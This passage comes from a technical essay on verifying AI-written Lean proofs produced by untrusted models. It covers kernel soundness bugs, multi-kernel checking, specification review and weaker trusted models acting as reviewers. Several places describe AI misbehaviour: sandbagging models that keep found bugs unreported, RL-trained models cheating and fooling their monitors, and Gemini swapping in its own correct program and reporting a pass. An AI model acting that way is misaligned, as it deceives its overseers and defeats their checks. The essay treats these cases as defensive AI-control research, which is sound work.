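Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three after using the company's internal models to attack Lean. The fixes first appeared on 21 August in *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), and *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes them more fully.

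| What failed | How the developers fixed it | What other kernels did |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's store of earlier equality tests, which could make an answer depend on the order of the questions | The kernel now reuses an answer only for the exact pair it tested | Nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent produced |
| The test for whether a term is a proposition, which answered "no" to some malformed terms | The kernel now rejects those terms | Nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe that lean4lean, another kernel, does not have the bug |
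| A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime, which could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | The runtime now freezes an object whose counter overflows | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, did not have the bug |

The last of these was in the same C++ codebase as the memory bug found in testing lean-zip. Any kernel written in Lean runs on that code too, so someone who adds a second kernel for safety should make sure that at least one of the two is written in a language other than Lean.

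Running two extra kernels, nanoda and lean4lean, would probably have stopped the false proofs from all four of these bugs, but neither would have been enough alone. A current copy of nanoda would have stopped the Collatz disproof and the false proofs from two of Selsam's three bugs. Lean4lean would probably have stopped the third, but it had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case. We can't infer from these cases how often several kernels would all accept a false proof designed to fool them.

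The August work also found a weakness outside Lean's own code. Lean uses a library called GMP for arithmetic on very large numbers, which makes GMP part of the trusted base, though few users would have thought to include it. Old versions of GMP have bugs that can, in rare cases, lead Lean to accept incorrect results, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions. The developers now require a newer version and limit the numbers the kernel will compute to 128 megabytes each by default.

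All three of Selsam's bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they are no reason to doubt proofs by honest authors, but they matter a great deal when the author is untrusted. The quick fixes are only partly reassuring, because developers can fix only the bugs that somebody reports, and a sandbagging model could find one and not report it. As a partial remedy, users can save an exported proof as a file and replay it whenever a kernel is fixed. The owner of a proof about the tank above the town would then learn if it passed in June but fails in August.

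### More kernels and a public test suite

Five kernels now come with Lean, and comparator's `--paranoid` option makes it use several independently written ones. The Lean Language Reference lists the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust). Con-leche and con-ron are verified kernels, meaning that they come with proofs that their code is correct. This makes programming errors much less likely, but it doesn't remove the need for trust, because something has to check those proofs too.

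Lean4lean shows that a proof checker can be partly verified without being independent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents it as the first complete kernel for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could also prove theorems about it. He has proved parts of the kernel correct, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. But he derived the program directly from the official kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* carries the warning that it is "not really an independent implementation". This is why it shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof. Nanoda, an unverified checker, did not have that bug.

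The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs kernels on a common set of exported proofs. In late November 2026 the set contained 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The site ranks kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept (soundness), then by how few valid ones they reject (completeness). The 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, were written in languages ranging from Rust and Haskell to COBOL. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. The other 27 accepted none, although some of them declined to judge a few. The official kernel and nanoda each rejected all 97.

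Checking a proof with a second kernel also takes little computing time. By the arena's measure, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes for Mathlib, nanoda needs 16, and the fastest entry needs about one. The bigger problem may be that a second kernel can reject valid proofs. Lean4lean rejected seven of the 150, including a very long one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. Anyone who required its agreement would have had to refuse that proof or investigate the disagreement. For a controller above a town, investigating seems well worth the effort.

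Claude, an AI, wrote one entire entry, a kernel in Vow, which is a new programming language intended for AI agents. The kernel's description in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the results on the same page show that it accepted two of the 97 invalid proofs. Nothing suggests sabotage, and the kernel declines many tests it can't handle, as a cautious checker should. Still, relying on the description would have been a mistake, and the public tests made that easy to see.

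A perfect score also has limits, because the invalid proofs cover only the kinds of mistake that people have thought of. Breitner (2026) announced *Lean Kernel Arena* in January, and by late February writing its tests had uncovered faults in both of the outside kernels that were then complete. He describes two gaps. The arena tests how a kernel handles an exported file, but not the sandbox, the export or the comparison of statements. It also lacks a clear specification of what a kernel should accept, other than the behaviour of the official kernel, so it includes 30 further tests of odd cases for which either answer is acceptable. More seriously, if the official kernel has an undiscovered bug, another kernel that copies the bug will lose no points.

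### A bet on expert scrutiny

If a false proof did get past comparator, experts might still spot it. Two people who work on formal methods disagree about how quickly, and in 2026 they bet $256 on it, with the loser to pay a charity of the winner's choice. One is a researcher who also works in computer security. The other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if all of this happens within a year of the announcement:

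- someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator;
- the proof attracts discussion on Lean's public forum, for instance because it seems to settle an important problem, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it;
- the proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a bug or vulnerability in Lean;
- at least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers the flaw.

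Lean can grade proofs automatically, which makes it very attractive to companies for reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and receives a reward for each success. The researcher thinks this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. If a company trained a model against both Lean and the systems that monitor the model, the model could also become good at fooling people. The researcher suspects that something like this may have begun already, since it isn't clear whether OpenAI's models found all their kernel bugs because somebody asked them to, or stumbled on some while chasing rewards. (Lean's developers attribute the three bugs in the table to adversarial testing, which suggests that somebody asked the models to look for them.) The researcher has also learned from security work that clever attacks keep turning up in places everyone had assumed were safe.

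The Lean programmer accepts most of this, including that more soundness bugs will come to light and that some capable model will exploit them. But the programmer doubts that a flawed proof could go undetected through two days of expert review, because Lean lets people inspect a proof at every stage, and a proof that the kernel wrongly accepts tends to look wrong elsewhere. For example, if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean text, Lean reports an error before the kernel receives it. Metaprograms that interfere with checking also need distinctive commands, which reviewers can often find with a text search. And a proof that has passed comparator exists as an exported file, so experts can examine it without running any of its author's code.

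The researcher answers that the Collatz disproof was an easy case, because both human reviewers and Claude could see that it cheated, and that future models will hide their tricks better. The programmer worries most about long proofs. Experts can audit a short proof by hand, but an AI can produce 100 million lines and put the flaw anywhere in them. The programmer also admits to having thought less about theorems whose statements are misleading, and one such theorem would be enough for the researcher to win the bet.

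The terms favour the programmer, because every condition has to hold within a single year and a flaw that takes experts 47 hours to find doesn't count. But a win for the programmer should reassure mathematicians more than tank owners, because experts will eagerly study a claimed solution to a famous problem for free, while nobody will spend two days on the proof for tank number 614. For such routine work, comparator's result is usually final, so the quality of its kernels and whether the user has kept them up to date matter most.

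## Reviewing what a theorem says

Comparator relies on the challenge file meaning what its owner intends, and no kernel can check that. Every kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so adding more kernels doesn't help.

Suppose an owner wants a program $f$ that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies only that the output is in order, meaning that no number in it is larger than the next. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers, so none are out of order, and the proof takes one line. The owner forgot to say that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. If $\mathrm{count}(v,x)$ is the number of times $v$ occurs in the list $x$, the repaired specification is

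$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{Ordered}(f(x)) \;\wedge\; \forall v:\ \mathrm{count}(v,f(x)) = \mathrm{count}(v,x).$$

For the input 3, 1, 3, the only valid output is now 1, 3, 3. Every list of numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement, so the new specification determines the output, though it still doesn't limit the program's running time.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real programming tasks with formal specifications, gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library that was cutting off part of some histograms. The specification for the repair requires a box that contains every point of the plot, with each side touching a point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by returning the same enormous box every time.

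A good specification can also be checked against the wrong program. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported a pass. The post warns that a model asked for a proof might likewise simplify the complicated parts of the code, where the bugs were, and prove the simpler version correct.

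### Six checks, in order

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. Checking the question takes several steps.

**Reviewers should read every definition the statement depends on**, directly or indirectly, down to the standard library, because familiar notation can mislead. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1,000 − 2,000 is 0. If the tank's specification used natural numbers and required that "1,000 minus the level is never below zero", it would be true of any tank at any level. *PROOFVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) points out a similar trap in Lean's square root, which returns 0 for negative numbers.

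Ordinary mathematical words can also be ambiguous. *FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions a problem posed by Paul Erdős that depends on what "density" means. An AI agent disproved it under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The reviewer can at least skip the proof because, as Mickus and Petkevičius observe, a strange helper lemma inside a complete proof can't make a faithful theorem false.

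**Reviewers can test the statement on known cases**, including some that should fail. A level of 1,000 litres should satisfy the tank's specification and 1,001 should violate it, so trying both would expose the subtraction mistake. The smallest cases are especially useful because authors tend to forget them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) contains Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals. AI auditors found that seven of the published theorems were false as printed, mostly because trivial assumptions were missing. One of them gives a probability an upper bound proportional to $\log \ell$, which fails when $\ell = 1$ because the bound is then zero and the probability is positive.

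**Reviewers can try to prove the negation of the statement.** If they succeed, either the owner's claim is false or the statement doesn't express it. This check should come before the search for a proof, because a statement whose proof a sound kernel has accepted should have no refutation. For *OpenFrontiers*, a collection of research problems, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran Lean's standard automatic tactics on 200 statements and confirmed that the tactics could neither prove nor refute any of them. A surprisingly easy proof is also a warning that the statement may be wrong. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's public library of open problems in Lean, plan to use the proving system AlphaProof from time to time to look for wrong statements.

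The untrusted model can help review a theorem statement by trying to refute it, since a kernel can check any refutation the model finds. Finding none is little evidence that the statement is right, because the model might be sandbagging. Refutation also catches only statements that are too strong. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is too weak, but nobody can refute it because it is true of a program that always returns an empty list.

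**Reviewers should check that the assumptions can be met.** A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible. Suppose the tank's model mistakenly required readings to be both at most 10 seconds apart and at least 20 seconds apart. No tank can meet both conditions, so a kernel would accept a proof that the level never passes 1,000 litres, or even 1 litre. Reviewers can rule this out by having the kernel confirm that a specific example meets every assumption. The example could be a tank holding 500 litres, with an inflow of 1 litre per second and a reading every 5 seconds.

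However, one example doesn't show that the assumptions are broad enough. Mickus and Petkevičius take a theorem about any two non-negative numbers and imagine an AI agent adding the assumption that both are at least 1. Many pairs still meet the assumptions, but the theorem no longer covers any pair with a number below 1. So the owner should also ask whether the real tank above the town meets the assumptions.

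**Alter the program to see whether wrong versions still pass.** Here are some sorting programs, with three possible specifications:

| Program | Output for 3, 1, 3 | In order | In order, same length as input | In order, rearrangement of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | nothing | passes | fails | fails |
| Returns zeros | 0, 0, 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| Sorts, but overwrites a number with its neighbour | 1, 1, 3 | passes | passes | fails |
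| Returns its input unchanged | 3, 1, 3 | fails | fails | fails |
| Sorts correctly | 1, 3, 3 | passes | passes | passes |

Requiring the same length rules out the empty-list program, so someone who tried only that program would wrongly think the specification was fixed. Ma and colleagues automated this kind of check by making single small changes to correct programs. Of 25,457 altered programs, 211 still passed. Not all of those indicate a bad specification, since a change may affect only something the specification deliberately leaves open. They also required the original faulty code to fail, which it did in all 1,709 cases.

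**Translating the statement back into plain language** is the last check, because the earlier ones often change the wording. The translator should be somebody who hasn't seen the owner's request, since anyone who has may describe what the owner asked for instead of what the statement means. The owner then compares the translation with the request. If the translation is "at each reading, the level is at most 1,000 litres", the owner can see that the statement doesn't limit the level between readings.

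### SWE-Proof's adversarial audit

Ma and colleagues needed specifications for 766 programming tasks, each based on a real bug report or change request. AI agents that could see the known correct fix wrote the specifications in three formal languages and one structured form of English. Four AI auditors then tried to find flaws in each specification. They could not see the fix and worked separately from the agents that wrote the specification.

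| Auditor's role | What it worked from | What it tried to produce | Clear | Defect found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A step-by-step map between the verified model and the real code, and a record of the modelling choices | A step at which the two could behave differently | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Strength | The frozen specification and the original report | A wrong program that passes | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
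| Faithfulness | The specification and the original report | A situation in which they disagree | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | Only what a model taking the benchmark would see | The fix itself | 2,984 | 18 | 0 |

Each role examined 3,002 specifications, although the published figures for strength add up to 3,001. An auditor's opinion alone didn't settle anything. For example, if the strength auditor claimed that a wrong program passed, the verifier ran the program and the result decided the matter. The disclosure role protects the benchmark as an exam and has little to do with whether a specification is right. The other three roles found four defects in about 9,000 reports.

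The number is low mostly because of the procedure. When an attack succeeded during construction, the specification went back for revision, so the table shows only what remained after the repairs. The specification writers also had the correct fix and its tests to work from, which someone specifying a new system would not have.

A separate experiment gives a more useful figure. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from only the original report and the code. Three auditors judged each one on five properties, and a majority had to accept all five. The share that passed was 46.0%, 60.0% or 61.4%, depending on the formal language. Mistakes of the empty-list kind, where a wrong program passes, affected only 3% to 6% of specifications. The main problem, found in 37% to 52% of cases, was that the specification described some of the required behaviour correctly and left out the rest. In the sorting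 example, such a specification would describe the sort correctly but omit a search function that the owner had also asked for. The first five checks above are poor at finding such gaps, because they all start from what the statement contains. Comparing the statement with the owner's request is most likely to find them.

The omissions affected how many tasks Claude fixed. It fixed 85.0% without a specification, did no better when it wrote its own, and fixed about 95% when given a correct one. A working program is also weak evidence of a good specification. About half of the specifications Claude wrote for tasks it fixed failed the audit, as did 92% of those for tasks it didn't fix.

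All these verdicts come from AI auditors, so they could be wrong. A stronger model repeated the audit without seeing the original verdicts. Its three votes agreed closely on whether a specification was faithful (Fleiss's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but three copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. It is more reassuring that the odds of a patch working were about 13 times higher when its specification passed the audit, because the auditors hadn't seen whether the patches worked.

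### Wrong statements in two mathematics benchmarks

OEIS Open is a benchmark of 492 unsolved conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model scores a point by proving a conjecture or its negation in Lean. A Google DeepMind team had used an AI agent to write the Lean statements. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, reused them without checking them, reasoning that some were probably wrong but that conjectures about integer sequences are fairly easy to state correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492.

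Adamczewski first checked Claude's proofs with an older tool, then rechecked them with comparator. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures because their Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the older tool had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. The score fell from 147 to 144, or from 30% to 29%.

The encyclopedia's own contributors found others after Adamczewski announced the results on their mailing list in August 2026, in a thread titled *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*. Within six hours, two contributors had each pointed out a disproof of the wrong statement. One statement mixed up two sequences. The other was meant to be that a sequence is defined for every positive whole number, but it also included zero, and the model disproved it using zero. A second AI, assigned to explain the finished proof in plain language,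 had noticed this and written that the argument did not disprove the original conjecture. The benchmark still counts such a disproof as a success, because it scores proofs against the formal statement as written.

Both of these disproofs cost about a dollar or less, whereas Claude's successes cost $10 on average. Adamczewski now recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settles for under $5. That seems a sensible rule, but it only works after somebody has tried the problem, and it could miss a wrong statement that is hard to prove. In an earlier review, people checked all 44 conjectures that DeepMind's own system had settled and found none wrongly stated, which is a little odd if wrong statements are easier to settle.

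FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 harder conjectures. *Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the statements, and an AI pipeline wrote the other 18, which Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed for faithfulness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that those 18 may still contain errors, since the benchmark's makers are not Lean experts, and says they were seeking further review. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. As of 29 October, the benchmark's public page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 as solved by anyone and mentioned no corrected statements, so the scores are unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest solution cost $47, well above the level that Adamczewski finds suspicious.

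Neither benchmark gives an overall error rate, because nobody has published a full check of the statements in either. Other projects have come closer to measuring one:

| Statements | Who wrote them | Who checked them | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues: 50 theorems | People, by hand, over ten months | People, then AI auditors in three rounds | The AI auditors found mistakes in 11 (22%) |
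| *Formal Conjectures*: 3,604 statements | Many contributors | Reviewers and users over time | 511 corrections by 2 October 2026 |
| Ma and colleagues: 500 tasks in each of three languages | Claude Opus 4.8 | Three AI auditors | 39% to 54% failed |
| Yao and colleagues: 200 problems | 93 copied from *Formal Conjectures*, 47 adapted, 60 new | Two AI reviewers, with up to two rounds of repair | Minor objections to 61 remained, none serious |

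These figures aren't comparable. A mathematical theorem is usually a single sentence with an agreed meaning, while a bug report is vague and may involve several functions. One statement in *Formal Conjectures* may have needed several corrections, and Yao and colleagues' figure describes what was left after repair. Only Ma and colleagues' figure measures automatic translation on its own, and it comes from one model.

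Browning and colleagues' result is the most worrying, because more than a fifth of the statements were wrong even though specialists had written them carefully and other team members had reviewed them in depth. This suggests that a single human reading is not enough even when everyone involved is honest. The team's instructions to the AI auditors are worth copying. The team asked them to look for errors in the statement and in every definition it relies on, suggested testing special cases, and invited them to look for a short proof or disproof. People reviewed everything the auditors reported, and the project fixed the mistakes before release. Nobody had found another mistake by early October, even though models had proved 40 of the 50 theorems by then.

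### A proposed audit standard for Lean proofs

Mickus and Petkevičius want projects to stop using "verified" as a single label. Their proposed standard, ProofVMM, gives each theorem two scores from 0 to 4. The technical score measures how complete the proof is:

- 0: a claim in ordinary prose;
- 1: a Lean statement without a finished proof;
- 2: a proof that depends on unfinished parts, or on a shortcut such as native evaluation;
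- 3: a complete proof that the kernel has checked, using only the standard axioms;
- 4: a proof that also fits the conventions of Mathlib and has passed review by its maintainers.

A reviewer compares the theorem's statement with the original claim and caps the credited score, which can never exceed the technical score. The cap is 4 for a faithful statement, 2 for a special case, and 0 for a statement that fails to establish the claim. A complete proof of a theorem with an unflagged assumption that both numbers are at least 1 scores 3 for technique but 0 for credit, because the theorem fails to establish the claim.

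Mickus and Petkevičius applied the standard to ten linked projects seeking a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The hosting platform marked five as proved. Three of those proved their full claim, and the other two proved only special cases with fixed numbers. Counting verified theorems would have made the projects look much more successful, because 88% of the individual entries were labeled "Proved". In a separate session on an open part of the same effort, a DeepSeek model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none brought the target closer.

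The standard was tried on only ten projects, and the people who designed it did the grading. Its top level also makes little sense outside mathematics, since Mathlib's maintainers would not adopt work such as a tank controller. The separate credit score seems worth having because it requires someone to record that a comparison with the original claim was made and what it found. The standard lets AI judges screen statements first but requires a person to confirm the result, because the judges also make mistakes.

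### Freezing a reviewed specification

After the review, the owner should freeze the specification by keeping a copy that the untrusted model cannot change, such as comparator's challenge file. The copy has to include the versions of Lean and its libraries, since a different library definition can change what the same text means. Yao and colleagues hold all of these constant for their 200 problems.

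Freezing the statement prevents the model from swapping in an easier theorem, whether as sabotage or as a well-meant simplification, but it doesn't correct a statement that was wrong to begin with. OEIS Open's checker compared each submission with its own copy of the statement, and for the conjecture about positive numbers, that copy included zero. The comparison itself was reliable, so every model ended up working on the wrong problem.

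The owner therefore needs a way to correct a frozen specification, and the corrected version should go through all six checks again. Ma and colleagues warn against continuing to add assumptions until a troublesome counterexample no longer applies, because the specification may then no longer describe the task. When a specification admitted a wrong program, they sent the specification back to the modelling stage and kept the program as a permanent test. They also recorded which version of the checking code had produced each result, so that they could find and redo the results that a change had made out of date. A tank owner could similarly record which version of the specification each of the 1,000 proofs refers to.

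It also matters who writes the first draft. A commenter on the LessWrong post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are the commenter's own and "hopefully random". This would be impractical for 3,604 conjectures, but the 1,000 tanks share a single specification, so their owner can write it by hand and have several people review it.

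## Using a weaker trusted model to review and repair

If 1,000 tanks share one specification, several people can review it. But 1,000 different machines would need 1,000 specifications, and if an untrusted model wrote them, few companies could pay experts to study each one. A trusted model could read them all first and pass the doubtful ones to people. Because the trusted model is weaker than the untrusted one, a company needs to know which parts of the work the trusted model can judge and how often it will be wrong.

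### What the trusted model should read

The trusted model should read the parts that are short and that depend on what somebody meant:

- the statement of each theorem, next to the owner's request;
- the definitions that the statement uses;
- any change to a specification, with the old and new versions side by side;
- the list of assumptions, including extra axioms and figures such as the maximum inflow.

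The trusted model can leave the proof, the helper lemmas and any solver's certificate to the kernel or certificate checker. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), which audits textbook mathematics in Lean, uses AI judges that receive each theorem's statement without its proof. One judge also receives the surrounding textbook prose, which may contain assumptions that the theorem doesn't repeat. A company could likewise give its reviewer the whole contract for a machine, not just one sentence.

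The trusted model is less useful for checking physical assumptions. It can detect that the inflow figure is missing or contradicts the manual, but it can't measure the flow.

### How a weak checker can rely on a strong author

A kernel can check proofs written by models far more capable than it is. Interactive proofs extend this idea by letting the checker ask questions. A strong prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier accepts or rejects it after asking the prover questions chosen partly at random.

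Suppose an AI claims that two large pipe networks have different layouts, so that no relabelling of the junctions turns one into the other. The owner can't tell whether this is true, but can test the AI by picking one network with a secret coin toss, shuffling its labels and asking the AI which network the owner picked. If the layouts differ, a strong enough AI can answer correctly every time. If the layouts are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the AI can only guess. The probability that it guesses correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

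Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this to AI models. Let $F^*(x)$ be the correct answer to input $x$. A verifier $V$ has soundness error $s$ if, for every prover $P$, every input $x$ and every wrong answer $y \ne F^*(x)$,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P] \le s.$$

This guarantee holds for every input and every prover, even one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. A Lean proof fits the same scheme, with one message from the prover, no random questions, and $s = 0$ if the kernel is sound.

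A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince the verifier that it is correct. Amit and colleagues call a model $\beta$-self-proving if it succeeds with probability at least $\beta$ on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. Since the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most $s$, the model must be right at least $\beta - s$ of the time.

Unlike soundness, $\beta$ is only an average, so a model that succeeds on 99% of inputs could still fail on the one that matters most, by accident or by sandbagging. The owner would then almost certainly get an inconvenient rejection rather than a wrong answer. Each retry gives a false claim another chance of being accepted, but with $s = 2^{-20}$, the chance that this happens in 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.1%.

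In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (the class PSPACE), which includes many problems in formal verification. *iSMC* (2026), for example, describes a model checker (a program that checks a system's possible behaviours against a specification) whose answers come with interactive proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) discusses protocols in which the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input, and an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation.

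However, somebody first has to define $F^*$ mathematically, write a verifier for that task and prove that the verifier is sound. Nobody has such a definition for "this specification says what the owner meant" or "inflow at this site never exceeds 2 litres per second". If a language model is used as the verifier instead, the guarantee no longer holds. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an experiment with language models in both roles. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the verifier lacked the necessary knowledge and its verdicts were close to chance. So if a trusted model reads specifications, we have to measure how often it is right.

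### How well AI models judge formal statements

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Lean translations of 227 statements from four university textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compared a translation with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled (Lean could process it) and both models gave it at least 9. Three people then graded Aristotle's translations of a random sample of the statements. Aristotle is a proving system from the company Harmonic.

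The automatic verdict matched the human majority on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%), and people confirmed 44 of the 46 that had passed. But six of the 59 hadn't compiled, so the judges decided only the other 53. Among those, the judges rejected four of the six that people considered wrong (about 67%) and three of the 47 that people considered right (about 6%). Six wrong translations are far too few for a precise estimate of how often the judges catch errors.

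The same judges did better on translations by a more error-prone agent, built on GPT-5.2. About 30% of the agent's translations that compiled were wrong, and the published figures imply that the judges caught roughly 91% of the wrong ones and rejected 9% of the right ones.

The closest match to a trusted model reviewing a stronger one is a further experiment from October 2026, in which GPT-5.2 alone judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections and found real translation errors in only four, so about 93% of the alarms were false. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, which is a reason for caution, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, though Lean proved the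 two equivalent. One of these pairs was identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 scored one copy 10 and the other 2.

False alarms become a larger share of all alarms as authors improve, even if the judge stays the same. If a fraction $e$ of the statements are wrong, and the judge misses a fraction $m$ of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction $f$ of the right ones, the share of alarms that are real is

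$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

With $m$ and $f$ both at 10%, Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of alarms are real when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only 8% are real when 1% are wrong.

For safety, it matters more how many of the newer models' errors GPT-5.2 missed. That number is unknown because nobody reviewed the 378 translations GPT-5.2 accepted.

The remedies tried didn't help much. Giving GPT-5.2 the library definitions behind each statement made almost no difference to its verdicts. When it graded the newer models' rejected translations five more times, most of the false alarms remained, and two of the four translations that really were wrong were accepted in a majority of the new grades. Adding Gemini as a second judge, from a different model family, helped little either. In a sample of 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, an expert found three wrong. Gemini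 had accepted all three and rejected two correct ones.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Two of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations, depending on the pair. Across the whole study, the majority accepted at least three translations that checks in Lean later showed to be wrong.

### How well AI models grade proofs

A proof kernel can't check arguments that exist only in prose, such as an engineer's case that a world model fits a site. Research on proof grading has the best data on what happens when the author is stronger than the reviewer.

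Some results favour small reviewers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders correctly judged 90.4% of AI-written proofs, GPT-5 89.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task 83.8%. A model of the same size without that training judged 70.7% correctly. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models on competition problems, though up to 25% less consistent, and that better prompts brought some of them level with the frontier models. But *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three cheaper models as graders, including the specially trained one, and rejected them because they were too inaccurate or favoured particular authors.

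Harder material widens the gap. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 AI reviewers on 1,860 steps that experts had spent over 500 hours marking. The steps came from solutions that three frontier models of the time wrote for recent olympiad problems. Weak reviewers failed by marking nearly every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B's published scores imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Letting a reviewer think for longer improved its results, but taking a majority vote over many quick judgements did not.

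Pandit and colleagues also found that models usually graded a higher share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. They conclude that checking is easier than solving, so a reviewer may not need to be as strong as the author. This is encouraging, but a reviewer that approved every step would match the author's success rate, so only accuracy above that rate is evidence of skill at checking.

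The author's strength can matter more than the reviewer's. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models review one another's answers to problems with known solutions. One reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every author had made mistakes, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger author's mistakes being on harder problems. Weak authors often contradicted themselves, whereas strong authors made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. These were honest errors by models that are now old, and the reviewers judged final answers along with the reasoning, so the exact rates won't carry over to specifications. But the lower catch rate for the stronger author is a concern for anyone who plans to have a weak model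 review a strong model's work.

Errors that people insert on purpose are also hard to grade. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put subtle mistakes into solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two experts agreed at 0.76. The best AI grader reached 0.53 without a reference solution and marking scheme, and none reached 0.70 even with them. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow it. So a company should test whether giving its reviewer the whole contract makes the reviews better or worse.

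*LemmaBench* (2026) reports that experts confirmed only 67% to 83% of the research mathematics proofs that an AI judge had accepted, though they reviewed just 44 proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows that the models that are best at writing proofs aren't always the best at checking them.

Good averages can hide these problems. Google's automatic grader, described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), gave 14 models average grades that correlated with human grades at 0.93 to 0.96, but its developers still recommend human checks on individual grades. Accurate averages are enough for ranking models, but the owner of a dangerous machine needs the grader to be right about the specification for that machine.

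### What to recheck after a repair

When the trusted model finds a problem, it can also try to repair it. What happens next depends on what it edited:

| What changed | What the owner needs |
|---|---|
| A proof step or a helper lemma | A fresh kernel check |
| The controller's code | A proof about the new code, a kernel check, and a check that the controller still does its job |
| The statement, or a definition or assumption it uses | A fresh review, a new proof and a kernel check |

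An edited proof needs no review, whichever model edited it. If the trusted model is too weak to repair a difficult proof, the untrusted model can do it. Comparator will reject the result if the statement has changed.

An edited statement can lose its meaning even when the editor is honest. Zhang and colleagues let their agent see Lean's error messages and revise its translations. On average, this raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges then rejected. Translations that took one or two steps passed the judges 83% of the time, and those that took 19 or more passed 11.5% of the time. (Some of that difference will be because harder statements take longer.)

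One translation was supposed to state that any non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition without containing the identity. The translated statement was therefore false. Three human reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

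If an edit only rewords a specification, a proof can replace the fresh review. The author proves that every program $f$ meets the new version exactly when it meets the old one:

$$\forall f:\quad \mathrm{Old}(f) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{New}(f).$$

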